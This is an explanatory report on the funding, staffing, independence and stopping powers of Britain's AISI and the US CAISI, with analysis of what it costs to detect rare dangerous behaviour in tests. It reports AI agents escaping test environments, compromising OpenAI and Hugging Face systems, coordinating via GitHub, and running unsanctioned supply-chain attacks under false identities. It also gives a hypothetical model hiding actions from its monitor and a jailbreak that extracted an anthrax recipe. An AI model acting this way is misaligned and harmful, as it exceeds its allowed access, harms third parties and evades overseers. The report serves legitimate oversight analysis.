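# The Funding, Staffing and Independence of AI Safety Institutes, and Their Power to Stop Work

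## What is an AI safety institute, and independent of whom?

An AI safety institute is a government office that tests the most advanced AI systems for dangerous abilities, such as hacking or making biological weapons, and reports what it finds. Private companies build nearly all of these systems, and most institutes cannot order those companies to do anything. Britain set up the first institute in November 2023, and the United States followed within the month. A New York Times report carried by The Indian Express in 2026 lists Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore among the countries with similar bodies. The British institute is now called the AI Security Institute (AISI). The American one has changed its name twice and is usually called CAISI, short for Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

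The institutes are also very small compared with the AI companies. In 2026, AI systems built by OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments and into other organisations' computers. An institute's ability to notice and end such an incident depends on its resources (money, staff and computing power), its independence from anyone who wants a particular result, and its authority to make someone stop. Public debate tends to treat these as a single issue, usually the budget. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 article in Transformer, separates resources from authority in the American case, arguing that even funding on the British scale might not give CAISI the authority to do its job.

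### From receiving a model to reporting on it

AISI cannot test every model. The AI Safety Institute (2024), as it was then called, said it chose models by estimated risk, using as rough proxies the amount of computing power used in training and how easily people would be able to get the model. The developer must then give the testers access. For an unreleased model, it does so under a voluntary agreement, and the access is limited, since companies do not tell AISI's researchers how they trained their leading models.

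The institute first runs automated sets of questions, which it describes as broad but shallow, to find where a model may be dangerous. Specialists then spend time trying to get the model to produce dangerous output (red-teaming). The institute also studies whether people do better at a harmful task with the model than with an ordinary search engine. To test AI agents (systems that pursue a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser), it sets a task and sees how far the agent gets without help.

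In one example of this work, reported in The Indian Express, four AISI experts asked a chatbot for the ingredients of anthrax, and it refused. They then used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, and it eventually produced a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. The same team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. The team sends such findings to the developer, which tries to fix the weakness and reports back.

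AISI publishes part of its work. It keeps its methods confidential so that nobody can game the tests, and it withholds commercial secrets and anything that touches national security. It can publish the rest quickly. Six days after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it kept from the public in April 2026 because of its hacking ability, AISI released its findings on the model.

The institute wrote in 2024 that it offers "a secondary check", does not aim to certify any system as "safe", and bears no responsibility for a developer's decision to release. The developer receives the institute's findings and is free to decide what to do with them.

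CAISI works similarly. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) records agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover tests before and after release. The centre's official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, confirms that such agreements are voluntary. It also lists a duty unusual for a testing laboratory, which is to represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology.

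### Regulators, non-profits and in-house teams

A regulator applies binding rules and can punish a company that breaks them. The nearest example in this field is the EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The Act obliges developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them for "systemic risks", as ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute* notes. Britain set up an institute instead. Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?*, written half a year after the first institute opened, observed that governments outside the EU and China had mostly declined to bind developers of advanced AI, and that several had also set up institutes. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, classes the EU Act as comprehensive regulation, AISI as pre-deployment evaluation, and the companies' own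 promises as self-governance. A company that turns AISI away breaks no law, because AISI depends on the companies' goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*.

METR, formerly ARC Evals, is a non-profit evaluator that does technical work similar to a safety institute's but belongs to no state. For the 2023 summit at which Britain launched its institute, METR and the institute demonstrated an AI agent whose only instruction was to steal a student volunteer's login details. The agent made a plan, researched the student accurately and drafted a convincing email, but failed to finish setting up the email account and the fake website. A non-profit does not answer to a minister, but it also lacks a minister's access to secrets. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the British institute's founding paper,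 partly justifies the institute on the ground that only governments hold the sensitive knowledge that some national-security tests require.

Developers also have their own safety teams. These teams do most of the testing, or at least did in 2023, when, according to the same founding paper, nobody outside the companies could verify their results. An in-house team can see how colleagues trained the model. Its managers can act on a warning within the hour, but they also have a product to sell.

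### Two institutes, seven names

The British institute began in April 2023 as a government taskforce. The OECD says it was first called the Foundation Model Taskforce; it soon became the Frontier AI Taskforce. According to The Indian Express, the institute grew out of a meeting that year between the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who told him that AI was advancing faster than they had expected. So the companies that the institute now tests helped bring it about. On 2 November 2023, at the end of a summit at Bletchley Park, Sunak's government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute.

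The institute was called the AI Safety Institute for fifteen months. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that had replaced Sunak's, renamed it the AI Security Institute to reflect a focus on weapons, cyber-attacks and crime. AISI remains a directorate of Kyle's former ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. At the end of November 2026 its directors were Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*.

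The American body started in November 2023, under President Biden, as the US AI Safety Institute. It was and still is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a standards agency in the Commerce Department. On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it CAISI, and Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* reports that its emphasis shifted to American competitiveness and foreign threats. The third name stems from President Trump's September 2026 order that federal agencies write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", which Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) quotes at length. By 12 October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) was using the name Center for Advancing Innovation and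 Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Here, "CAISI" refers to the body in all three periods.

### Independent of whom?

Both governments and the press call these bodies independent but seldom say what they are independent of. The British founding paper uses the phrase "independent of commercial pressures". An Associated Press article carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), calls CAISI an independent division of the Commerce Department. The same article cites two unnamed former officials who said that officials there had to start reporting informally to the White House.

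Software engineers use "independent" more strictly. NASA has a second team check software that missions and lives depend on, which it calls independent verification and validation. Verification asks whether the developers are building the product right, and validation asks whether they are building the right product. NASA's *IV&V Overview* takes its definition of independence from the engineering body IEEE and divides it into technical, managerial and financial independence. The National Academies used the same three dimensions in 1993 and described their basis as the checking team's freedom to work without interference or restraint. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) apply the test to AI and say that the checkers must be a separate team with separate managers and a separate budget, because one of these is not enough.

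Technical independence means that evaluators rely on their own expertise and form their own view of what might go wrong. AISI's red team was technically independent when it attacked the chatbot with its own algorithm. An evaluator that only reran the developer's test suite and confirmed the scores would not be technically independent, even if its staff were honest.

Managerial independence concerns who decides what to test, when testing is finished and whether to release the findings. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest asking who can fire the supervisor. For example, an embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside a company with access like an employee's. If the company picks the evaluator and can end the contract, the evaluator has little managerial independence despite this access.

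Financial independence depends on who controls the budget. Public money pays for AISI, so no developer can punish a harsh report by cutting off funds. Financial independence also depends on personal investments. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair and an early investor in Anthropic, sold his stake after he joined.

AISI does fairly well on this test even though it needs a developer's permission to see an unreleased model at all, which is a reason to be suspicious of the test. NASA runs the missions whose software it checks and can insist on seeing that software, so its three criteria cover only who controls the checker. They don't cover whether the checker can get access to what it checks, which can't be assumed for an AI institute.

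NASA's criteria have another gap. They cover independence from the developer, but a government institute also needs independence from the government of the day. The renaming of the British institute is a mild example. In February 2024 the institute published a test of biased career advice as a sample of its work. The model recommended diplomacy 93% of the time for a teenager with affluent parents and an interest in French and history, but 13% of the time for the same teenager with poorer parents. A year later the new UK government announced in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute would not focus on bias. Kyle maintained in the same notice that the institute's work would not change.

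By the AI Security Institute's own standard, the renaming made it somewhat less independent. In explaining why outside evaluations carry weight, AISI includes freedom from conflicts of interest "in choosing which risks to evaluate for". Whether the renaming was interference is less clear, because a minister may surely set the priorities of a public laboratory, and nobody altered a finding. The notice also announced a partnership between the government and Anthropic, one of the companies that AISI tests, with economic growth as a stated aim. None of this shows that AISI softened a result, but it does show that a body can be independent of the companies and still belong to a ministry that wants things from them.

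Foreign governments can also affect an institute's independence. In October 2026 The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* cited earlier reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete. By then AISI had gained access to the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The minister responsible, Kanishka Narayan, conceded that a country that relies on another's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

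### Three kinds of stop

Independence protects a judgement but does not give anyone the power to act on it. Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop, which different parties hold today. "Stop" also covers three separate acts, which require quite different powers.

An evaluator can halt its own tests without a law or anyone's consent. This power matters because a test can do harm. When Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 of its evaluation transcripts in 2026, it found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which its Claude models had reached the internet from a third party's test environment and entered the live systems of real organisations. Whoever ran that environment could have switched it off if they had seen some sign that anything was wrong.

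Halting a developer's training or internal use of a model is much harder, since somebody has to make the company shut down work on its own machines. The largest incident of 2026 arose from such internal work, which a power to forbid the sale of a model would not have covered. Between May and July, agents in OpenAI's internal training runs and hacking evaluations bypassed network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

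People usually think of stopping AI work as halting a release. The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted regulators to be able to block releases that appear unsafe, and AISI disclaims responsibility for release decisions. But a release is the last of what Rosenbacke and colleagues describe as potentially hundreds of decisions. They propose a supervisor inside each laboratory who could forbid training runs above a set size, releases above a set level of capability, or letting agents operate outside a sealed test environment. Of these powers, only the veto over releases depends on a product being ready for the public.

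Suppose an evaluator has 500 staff and a budget of a billion dollars a year, all of it paid by one developer under a contract that expires each December. In November its testers find that a model still in training has learned to hide its actions from the software that monitors it. The developer asks whether the report could wait until the new year, and the evaluator's director agrees because the evaluator needs the contract renewed to pay its staff in January. Now suppose a parliament replaces the contract with a guaranteed grant of the same size and nothing else changes. The director publishes the report the same day, but the developer disagrees with it and continues the training run, because no law or contract requires anyone to stop it.

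## How large is the gap in money and staff?

No institute has a billion dollars a year like that imaginary evaluator. AISI, which calls itself the largest and best-funded team of its kind in the world, plans to spend £60 million in the financial year to March 2027. That is about $80 million at the exchange rate Hürriyet Daily News used in October 2026. CAISI had about $15 million for the US fiscal year ending in September 2026.

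| Institute | Year | Money | In US dollars | Staff | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | April 2025 to March 2026 | £66m | $89m | Over 100 technical staff | UK taxpayers |
| AISI | April 2026 to March 2027 | £60m | $80m | Over 100 technical staff (July 2026) | UK taxpayers |
| CAISI | Fiscal 2024 and 2025 | $10m each year | $10m each year | No figure | US taxpayers |
| CAISI | Fiscal 2026 | About $15m | About $15m | Perhaps 30 (July 2026) | US taxpayers, including $5m from a federal loan |

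The staff numbers are rougher than the budgets. DSIT (2026), the British science ministry, reported in its annual accounts that AISI had grown to over 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 advanced models. The Indian Express's figure of "roughly 100 employees" probably covers only these technical staff, because AISI also has policy, operations and strategy teams. The American figure is inferred from a July 2026 report in Transformer that AISI had more than three times CAISI's staff. That would put CAISI at about 30 people if both counts cover the same kinds of job.

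### How the British figures fit together

The press quotes four sums for AISI: about £66 million, £240 million, £360 million and £120 million. They cover different periods.

The smallest figure is the budget for a single year. In an October 2025 spending plan, DSIT (2025) gave the AI Security Institute (AISI) £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years, up to March 2030. On its website, AISI still gives its funding as £66 million "per financial year". The four later years add up to £240 million, which the government had awarded in June 2025, as Civil Service World reported in *Spending Review*. The £240 million therefore covers only those four years and excludes the £66 million. Mint gives both figures in one sentence, and a reader who divides one by the other will wrongly conclude that the money lasts about three and a half years.

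The plan cut funding by 9% and then held it flat for three years, without adjusting for inflation. DSIT explained in a footnote that the money was meant "to maintain current operations", while its overall research budget would grow faster than inflation. For comparison, the same plan gives £131 million in 2026/27 to the National Measurement System, the laboratories that maintain the country's units and standards of measurement.

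The £360 million comes from the May 2026 article in The Indian Express, which doesn't say which years it covers. It is more likely to be a total since 2023 than the sum of the £240 million and the £120 million in the October 2026 budget, because the article appeared five months before that budget. The five years from April 2025 account for £306 million, which would leave £54 million for the taskforce and the institute's early years.

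Most recently, HM Treasury promised AISI "an additional £120 million" in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), but did not say over how long. Another award in the same package, for research on AI and the economy, is spread over three years. If AISI's money is too, its budget will rise by £40 million a year to £100 million. That would be an increase of two thirds, which is large for a public laboratory. The technology industry's trade association, techUK, had asked for an increase in *Budget Bytes* (2026), so at least some of the industry wants AISI to be better funded.

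All this money is public, although the ministry that provides it may change. Junior minister Ruth Anderson said in 2026 that AISI would become part of the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, Computer Weekly reported.

### Why the American bill stops at $20 million

Congress gave CAISI $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The other $5 million in the table is half of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances improvements to government computing. CAISI gets the loan over two years, so its income will fall after that unless Congress acts.

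Transformer estimates that AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding, based on £66 million for AISI and $15 million for CAISI. With this year's £60 million for AISI, the multiple is a little over five, or eight if the loan is also excluded from CAISI's funding.

A House bill, H.R. 9363, would write CAISI into law and give it $20 million a year. At a hearing in July 2026, the day after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, the bill's sponsor, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, put the real need at "closer to $100 million a year". He had already offered an amendment for that amount and withdrawn it. FedScoop reports that he withdrew it because nobody could yet know what CAISI would need. Transformer, citing two people familiar with the talks, reports that he did so because House rules stop a bill from authorising more than a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee,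 which is $20 million for CAISI.

Both may be true, but neither number comes from a costed list of tests. The lower one is a procedural limit, and the higher one is a congressman's informed guess. If the budget of Britain's AISI does rise to £100 million, it will be nearly seven times the $20 million that CAISI would get under the bill.

### What should the budgets be compared with?

The most dramatic comparisons, which set a developer's valuation against AISI's annual budget, are of very little use for measuring the gap, because a valuation is based on what investors will pay for a share of all future profits, while the budget is one year's spending. For example, The Indian Express wrote in May 2026 that Anthropic could soon be worth $900 billion, which is about 11,000 times AISI's annual budget.

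Revenue at least covers a single year, but it measures what customers buy. A company could double its sales of an existing model without creating anything new for an institute to test. Capital spending is also a flawed measure, because most of it goes on data centres that last for years and serve paying customers as well as researchers.

Spending on research staff and computing for research would be a much better measure, since it tracks how fast a developer produces new models and abilities. A developer would have to spend $8 billion a year on research to outspend AISI a hundredfold, and $80 billion to outspend it a thousandfold. Developers seldom publish their research spending separately from the cost of serving customers, but two smaller numbers give some idea of the scale.

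According to The Indian Express, many of AISI's staff gave up multimillion-dollar pay packages at AI companies. If such a package is worth $2 million a year, the least that "multimillion" can mean, AISI's $80 million would hire 40 such people, with nothing left for computers or an office, and CAISI's $10 million from Congress would hire five. This exaggerates the gap somewhat, because packages of that size may include shares or cover several years, and developers presumably offer them to the people they most want.

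OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million in credits for using their models to Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, which is separate from AISI. That maximum is more than three times AISI's budget for the year. The credits probably cost the companies less than their face value, and the Treasury gives no end date for them.

The best comparison would be with what developers spend on safety and security, because this is the work an outside evaluator checks. It could also make the gap look much smaller. If a developer had 300 people working on safety, they would outnumber AISI's technical staff by only three to one, although AISI has several developers to cover. Developers publish very little about this spending. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* gives a rare public figure, OpenAI's £5.6 million for AISI's research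 programme on alignment (making AI act as its designers intend). But this is a contribution to outside research and doesn't show the size of OpenAI's own safety teams.

An institute has enough money if it can pay for the tests that would find the danger, and AISI itself has warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", as MLex reported in *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). The ratio between an institute's budget and a company's does not settle whether the institute can pay for those tests. A company's auditor spends far less than the company does, and nobody thinks the two budgets should match.

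### Hiring against multimillion-dollar offers

Most of the AI Security Institute's offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000 a year. Its *Misuse Red Team* advert, which closed in September 2026, offered £145,000 to a researcher at the highest level, made up of a base salary of £74,605 and a "technical allowance" of £70,395. The institute also pays 28.97% of the base salary, about £21,600, into a pension.

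The top package was also £145,000 a year earlier, with a base salary of £68,770, according to the advert that IT Jobs Watch copied as *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*. AISI has since raised the base by £5,835 and cut the allowance by the same amount.

CAISI pays about the same as AISI. NIST (2025), its parent agency, offered an AI research scientist between $120,579 and $195,200 in December 2025. Two months later, NIST's *Research Engineer/Scientist, Agent Security* (2026) advertised up to $197,200. AISI's £145,000 is about $195,000. So Britain's much larger budget lets AISI hire more people, but not offer each of them a higher salary. An offer of $2 million would be about ten times what either institute pays its best-paid researchers.

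Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, conceded at the July hearing that such experts could easily earn more in the private sector. CAISI's job notices support his claim. NIST advertised the agent-security post under a special power to hire directly for jobs with a "severe shortage of candidates", which lets it skip the usual rating and ranking of applicants. It used the same power to recruit for a post evaluating biological AI models.

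Job security in government, which might make up for some of the lost pay, is also limited. A recruit to the agent-security team may have to serve a trial year, after which the job ends unless the recruit gets written certification that keeping them on "advances the public interest". The appointment can then run for up to four years without a new competition.

CAISI's leadership is even less stable. Chris Fall resigned as director in July 2026 after three months. According to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*, he was the third head of the centre to leave in about twelve months. His predecessor, Collin Burns, lasted four days before the administration pushed him out over his ties to Anthropic, where he had been a researcher. In November ABC News described the centre as "tiny" and still without a permanent leader. Reuters had already relayed a report that the White House planned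 to take three of its senior officials, a tenth of its staff if CAISI has about 30 people.

Burns's removal matters beyond the one vacancy because most people who know how to build and break a frontier model learned it at a developer. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, once led a team at OpenAI, and Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, led alignment work there. A government that rules out people who have worked at a developer has fewer candidates in a field where it already reports a severe shortage.

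Kratsios's answer is to recruit talented people for "tours of duty", a phrase some of AISI's staff also use for their own time in government. This makes good financial sense, because many more people can afford a short stay than a long one. Someone who turns down $2 million a year for a $195,000 salary gives up about $3.6 million over two years, but $18 million over ten. A recent arrival also knows how developers currently work, which matters to an institute that cannot see how those developers trained their models.

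The drawback of short tours is constant replacement. If each of AISI's 100 technical staff stayed for two years, the institute would have to hire 50 people a year to stay the same size, or 25 if they stayed for four. The institute also loses some knowledge of how past tests went wrong whenever someone leaves, and a tester who expects to go back to a developer has a reason not to offend one. Short tours probably suit a red team, whose methods go out of date quickly anyway, but are much less suitable for posts that need deep security vetting.

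### What a headcount leaves out

A hundred testers are not interchangeable, as hiring for AISI's biology team shows. The AI Security Institute's summer 2026 advert, *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*, lists as criteria hands-on experience with AI models for tasks such as designing proteins, strong programming skills, and enough knowledge of molecular biology to judge whether a result on a computer would hold up in a laboratory. The successful candidate must then pass Developed Vetting, a high level of British security clearance that typically requires around ten years' residence in the UK. Few people can meet all of those conditions, and drug companies would presumably want to hire most of those who can.

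The red-team post, by contrast, may be open to applicants of any nationality, but a skilled hacker can't do a virologist's work. AISI lists seven research areas on its website, from cyber misuse to AI's influence on people's opinions, and chemical and biological weapons are an eighth. If AISI divided its technical staff evenly, each area would have about a dozen.

CAISI's staff are spread more thinly. At the end of 2025, CAISI had seventeen tasks to carry out under the White House's AI Action Plan, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST’s CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities*. That left fewer than two people per task, and CAISI also had testing agreements with developers to carry out.

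In some respects, headcount understates what an institute can do. CAISI planned to bring in guest researchers and work with non-profits. AISI has more than £15 million for grants to outside scientists and priority access to public supercomputers that cost over £1.5 billion. It shares those machines with other users, so their cost should not be added to its budget, but the access means it does not have to pay for all its computing out of its £60 million budget.

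The most serious omission is night and weekend cover. AI agents work through those hours, and someone has to be awake to notice when they do something wrong. A year has 8,760 hours. An AISI employee with 25 days of leave and eight public holidays works about 227 days, or some 1,700 hours at seven and a half hours a day. Staffing one post around the clock therefore takes more than five people, not counting cover for sick leave. Staffing two posts, so that nobody has to judge an emergency alone, takes at least ten people, which is a tenth of AISI's technical staff and about a third of CAISI's.

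AISI does not advertise its research posts as shift work. The biology post, for instance, asks for at least nine days a fortnight, with three days a week in the London office. These terms suit a research laboratory but would be a poor basis for an emergency service. The British government seems to have drawn the same distinction in October 2026. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) records that, alongside AISI's £120 million, the government set aside £40 million for a new National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents with rogue agents.

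## What does it cost to find dangerous behaviour in a test?

Whether £60 million a year is enough for AISI depends on what a useful test costs, and that cost rises steeply when the dangerous behaviour is rare. An AI agent may solve a task properly on one attempt and break into a stranger's server on the next, so evaluators repeat each test, calling each attempt a run.

### How many runs are enough?

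Suppose a model misbehaves in a fraction p of its runs, and no run affects any other. The chance that a single run is clean is 1 − p, and the chance that n runs are all clean is (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing the behaviour at least once is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a behaviour occurs in a fraction p of runs, the chance of not seeing it in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, that figure must be no more than 0.05, so n must be at least ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p). A behaviour that occurs in 1% of runs needs 299 runs, and one that occurs in 0.1% needs 2,995. Dividing three by p gives nearly the same answers.

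The formula also shows how little a short clean test proves. After ten clean runs, an institute can say with 95% confidence only that the rate of dangerous behaviour is below 26%. It needs 299 clean runs to lower that limit to about 1%.

Real counts of this kind are scarce, but AISI's *Incident Report* gives some from July 2026. AISI set agents a hacking challenge inside a cyber range (a simulated computer network) and ran it 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the live internet. This happened in one of the 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (2.9%) and nine of the 43 runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5 (21%).

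If a model misbehaved as often as Mythos 5, AISI would need 13 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour. At Sol's rate, it would need 104. AISI ran Sol 35 times, which gave it only a 64% chance at that rate. Because AISI saw only one case in Sol, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.07% to 15%. The other five models had 44 runs between them, about nine each, and none misbehaved. But a model that misbehaved as often as Mythos 5 would still have about a one in eight chance of not misbehaving in nine runs.

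These calculations treat the runs as independent, but they weren't. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It added instructions for reusing the accounts and files it had left there, and later agents found and used them. If three agents misbehave because of what a fourth left behind, an evaluator has seen something closer to one case than to four. Some runs also shared a mistake in the prompt, which led agents to believe, wrongly, that they could not solve the task without going beyond its limits. AISI was also comparing two ranges, so the runs did not all pose the same problem. The 21% is therefore a poor guide to how Mythos 5 behaves elsewhere, and AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

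Repeating the same test can also miss dangerous behaviour. Suppose one scenario in a hundred always makes a model misbehave and the other 99 never do. The model misbehaves in 1% of runs across all the scenarios, but an evaluator who picks one scenario at random and runs it 299 times has only a 1% chance of seeing the misbehaviour. Running each of the hundred scenarios once would reveal it for certain. Variety therefore matters as much as repetition, and someone has to invent the scenarios.

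Someone also has to notice the behaviour. AISI's tests produce thousands of transcripts, many of them dozens of pages long. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* covers 6,390 of them. If reviewers catch only half the cases, a behaviour that occurs in 1% of runs takes 598 runs to find instead of 299. After the July incident, AISI used software to scan the transcripts and had experts read what mattered.

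### What a run costs

The most recent prices come from tests on Zero Energy, a cyber range that imitates the well-defended network of a fictional research company. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reported that the two OpenAI models had taken over the network without human help. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reported that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed.

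AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of text about the length of a short word. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run used 73.1 million tokens, took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The median GPT-6 Astra run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The table uses $168 in the formula, assuming that an average run costs about as much as the median one.

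| Share of runs with the behaviour | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing it | Cost at $168 a run |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | $4,900 |
| 1% | 299 | $50,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | $503,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | $5.0m |

AISI could afford any one of these tests. The last would take half of CAISI's annual funding from Congress. But each row covers only one model in one kind of test, and an institute has to deal with several developers, several risks and frequent new versions. Donated credits may cover some of the cost.

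For tests like Zero Energy, people probably cost more than computing. The test was cheap to run because the models succeeded every time, so a single run was enough to show the danger. But AISI spent five months building the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, with help from the security company SpecterOps. One researcher on AISI's top package earns about $81,000 in five months, which would pay for about 480 median runs.

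That work also quickly lost much of its value. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range. Two models now solve it every time, so AISI can't use it to tell which of them is the better hacker. AISI will also have to repair the range, because a badly configured router let the models reach internal systems from the start.

### Longer runs or more runs?

Evaluators normally limit how many tokens an agent may use in a run. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with Irregular, another evaluator, found that low limits understated models' hacking ability. In July, AISI's *More compute, more capability* measured the effect more broadly. Its researchers raised the limit step by step and recorded how often and how reliably each model succeeded, how many tokens it used, and how hard the tasks were. The underlying study, *How Inference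 Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* by McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, covered up to 12 models and seven sets of tasks in software, mathematics, medicine and cybersecurity.

About 8% of AISI's narrow hacking tasks remained unsolved until the token limit reached 10 million or more, and some needed 50 million. With a limit below 30 million, no model finished The Last Ones, an older cyber range that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million improved results on software tasks by about 25%.

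The token limit changes what a minister would learn about the risk. AISI measures a model by its "80% time horizon", the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes four times out of five. The best models had a horizon of about two hours on hacking tasks with 2.5 million tokens per task, and about 14 hours with 50 million. The trend for models released over the past year was also about 60% steeper at the higher limit, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. An institute that can afford only short runs would therefore underestimate both the present danger and how fast it is growing.

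Longer runs do not always help. On a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within the usual token limit. AISI thinks extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. Agents can do this in hacking, which is also one of the most dangerous fields.

The number of tokens an agent needs for a task grows roughly in line with the time a person would need. AISI estimates that an agent uses thousands of tokens for work that would take a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. At GPT-6.2 Astra's price of about $2.30 per million, a billion tokens cost about $2,300. Finding a behaviour that occurs in 1% of runs of that length would cost nearly $700,000, and finding one that occurs in 0.1% would cost nearly $7 million, which are large sums relative to AISI's budget.

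With a fixed number of tokens, longer runs mean fewer runs. A billion tokens is enough for 400 runs of 2.5 million tokens or 20 runs of 50 million. The 400 short runs have a 98% chance of revealing a behaviour that occurs in 1% of such runs, but no chance of revealing one that appears only after the agent has spent 10 million tokens failing at its task. The 20 long runs could reveal that late behaviour, but would have only an 18% chance of doing so if it occurs in 1% of such runs. The AI Security Institute faced this choice on The Last Ones, where it gave three older models an average of 15 runs each up to 10 million tokens, but only five up to 100 million. Fifteen runs have a 79% chance of revealing a behaviour that occurs in one run in ten, while five runs have a 41% chance.

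One way to reduce the cost of testing is to stop when the answer is already clear. Evaluators usually decide in advance how many times to repeat every task. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, by Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, criticises this as either wasteful or unreliable, depending on what the evaluator wants to know. In 2026 AISI released optstop, a free tool that determines when to stop while the test is running. According to AISI's *Optimal stopping*, the tool continually updates an estimate of the model's score and a range of likely values around it. It stops the test when that range is narrow enough or when more runs no longer change it. Otherwise, the test continues to its planned end.

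In *Knowing When to Stop*, the paper that introduces optstop, Pilditch tried the tool on a test of 200 questions, each asked ten times, for a total of 2,000 planned trials. Across nine settings, optstop removed between 57% and 97% of the trials, leaving between 60 and 860, without changing the overall conclusions.

Savings that large are unlikely in a search for rare misbehaviour. Pilditch's trials used public question sets, where the aim is to estimate an average score, and a score of about 70% soon becomes clear. For a behaviour that occurs in 1% of runs, the evaluator still needs 299 runs, and no method of stopping early can reduce that number. AISI therefore designed the tool to require more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%. The tool probably helps safety mainly by saving money on easy questions, which an institute can then spend on testing long tasks or rare behaviour.

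### What AISI found in GPT-6 Astra

In the worst episode of the July incident, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that the real target uses. AISI wanted to know how common this behaviour was, but repeating the test for real would have put more strangers at risk, so it simulated the whole test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) describes the 100 simulated scenarios AISI used to study Mythos 5. AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a similar way before the model's public release.

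*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes a test using 100 scenarios written by an AI model. In each, an agent faces a difficult hacking challenge, has already failed several times, and seems to have internet access by accident. The researchers set aside the ten scenarios that had provoked Astra most in early tests for closer study, and used the other 90 to measure its behaviour more generally. They ran each scenario five times. Other AI models simulated the internet, including the websites and the people, so nothing Astra did could reach a real computer. OpenAI's filters against hacking were off.

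Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5. In a typical case, Astra found that the target used a piece of open-source software and looked up its maintainer. It then wrote malicious code, opened an account under a false identity and submitted the code to the maintainer. Nobody had suggested such an attack. Many runs ended earlier because Astra could not get past the simulated checks for opening an account, so longer runs might have produced a higher figure.

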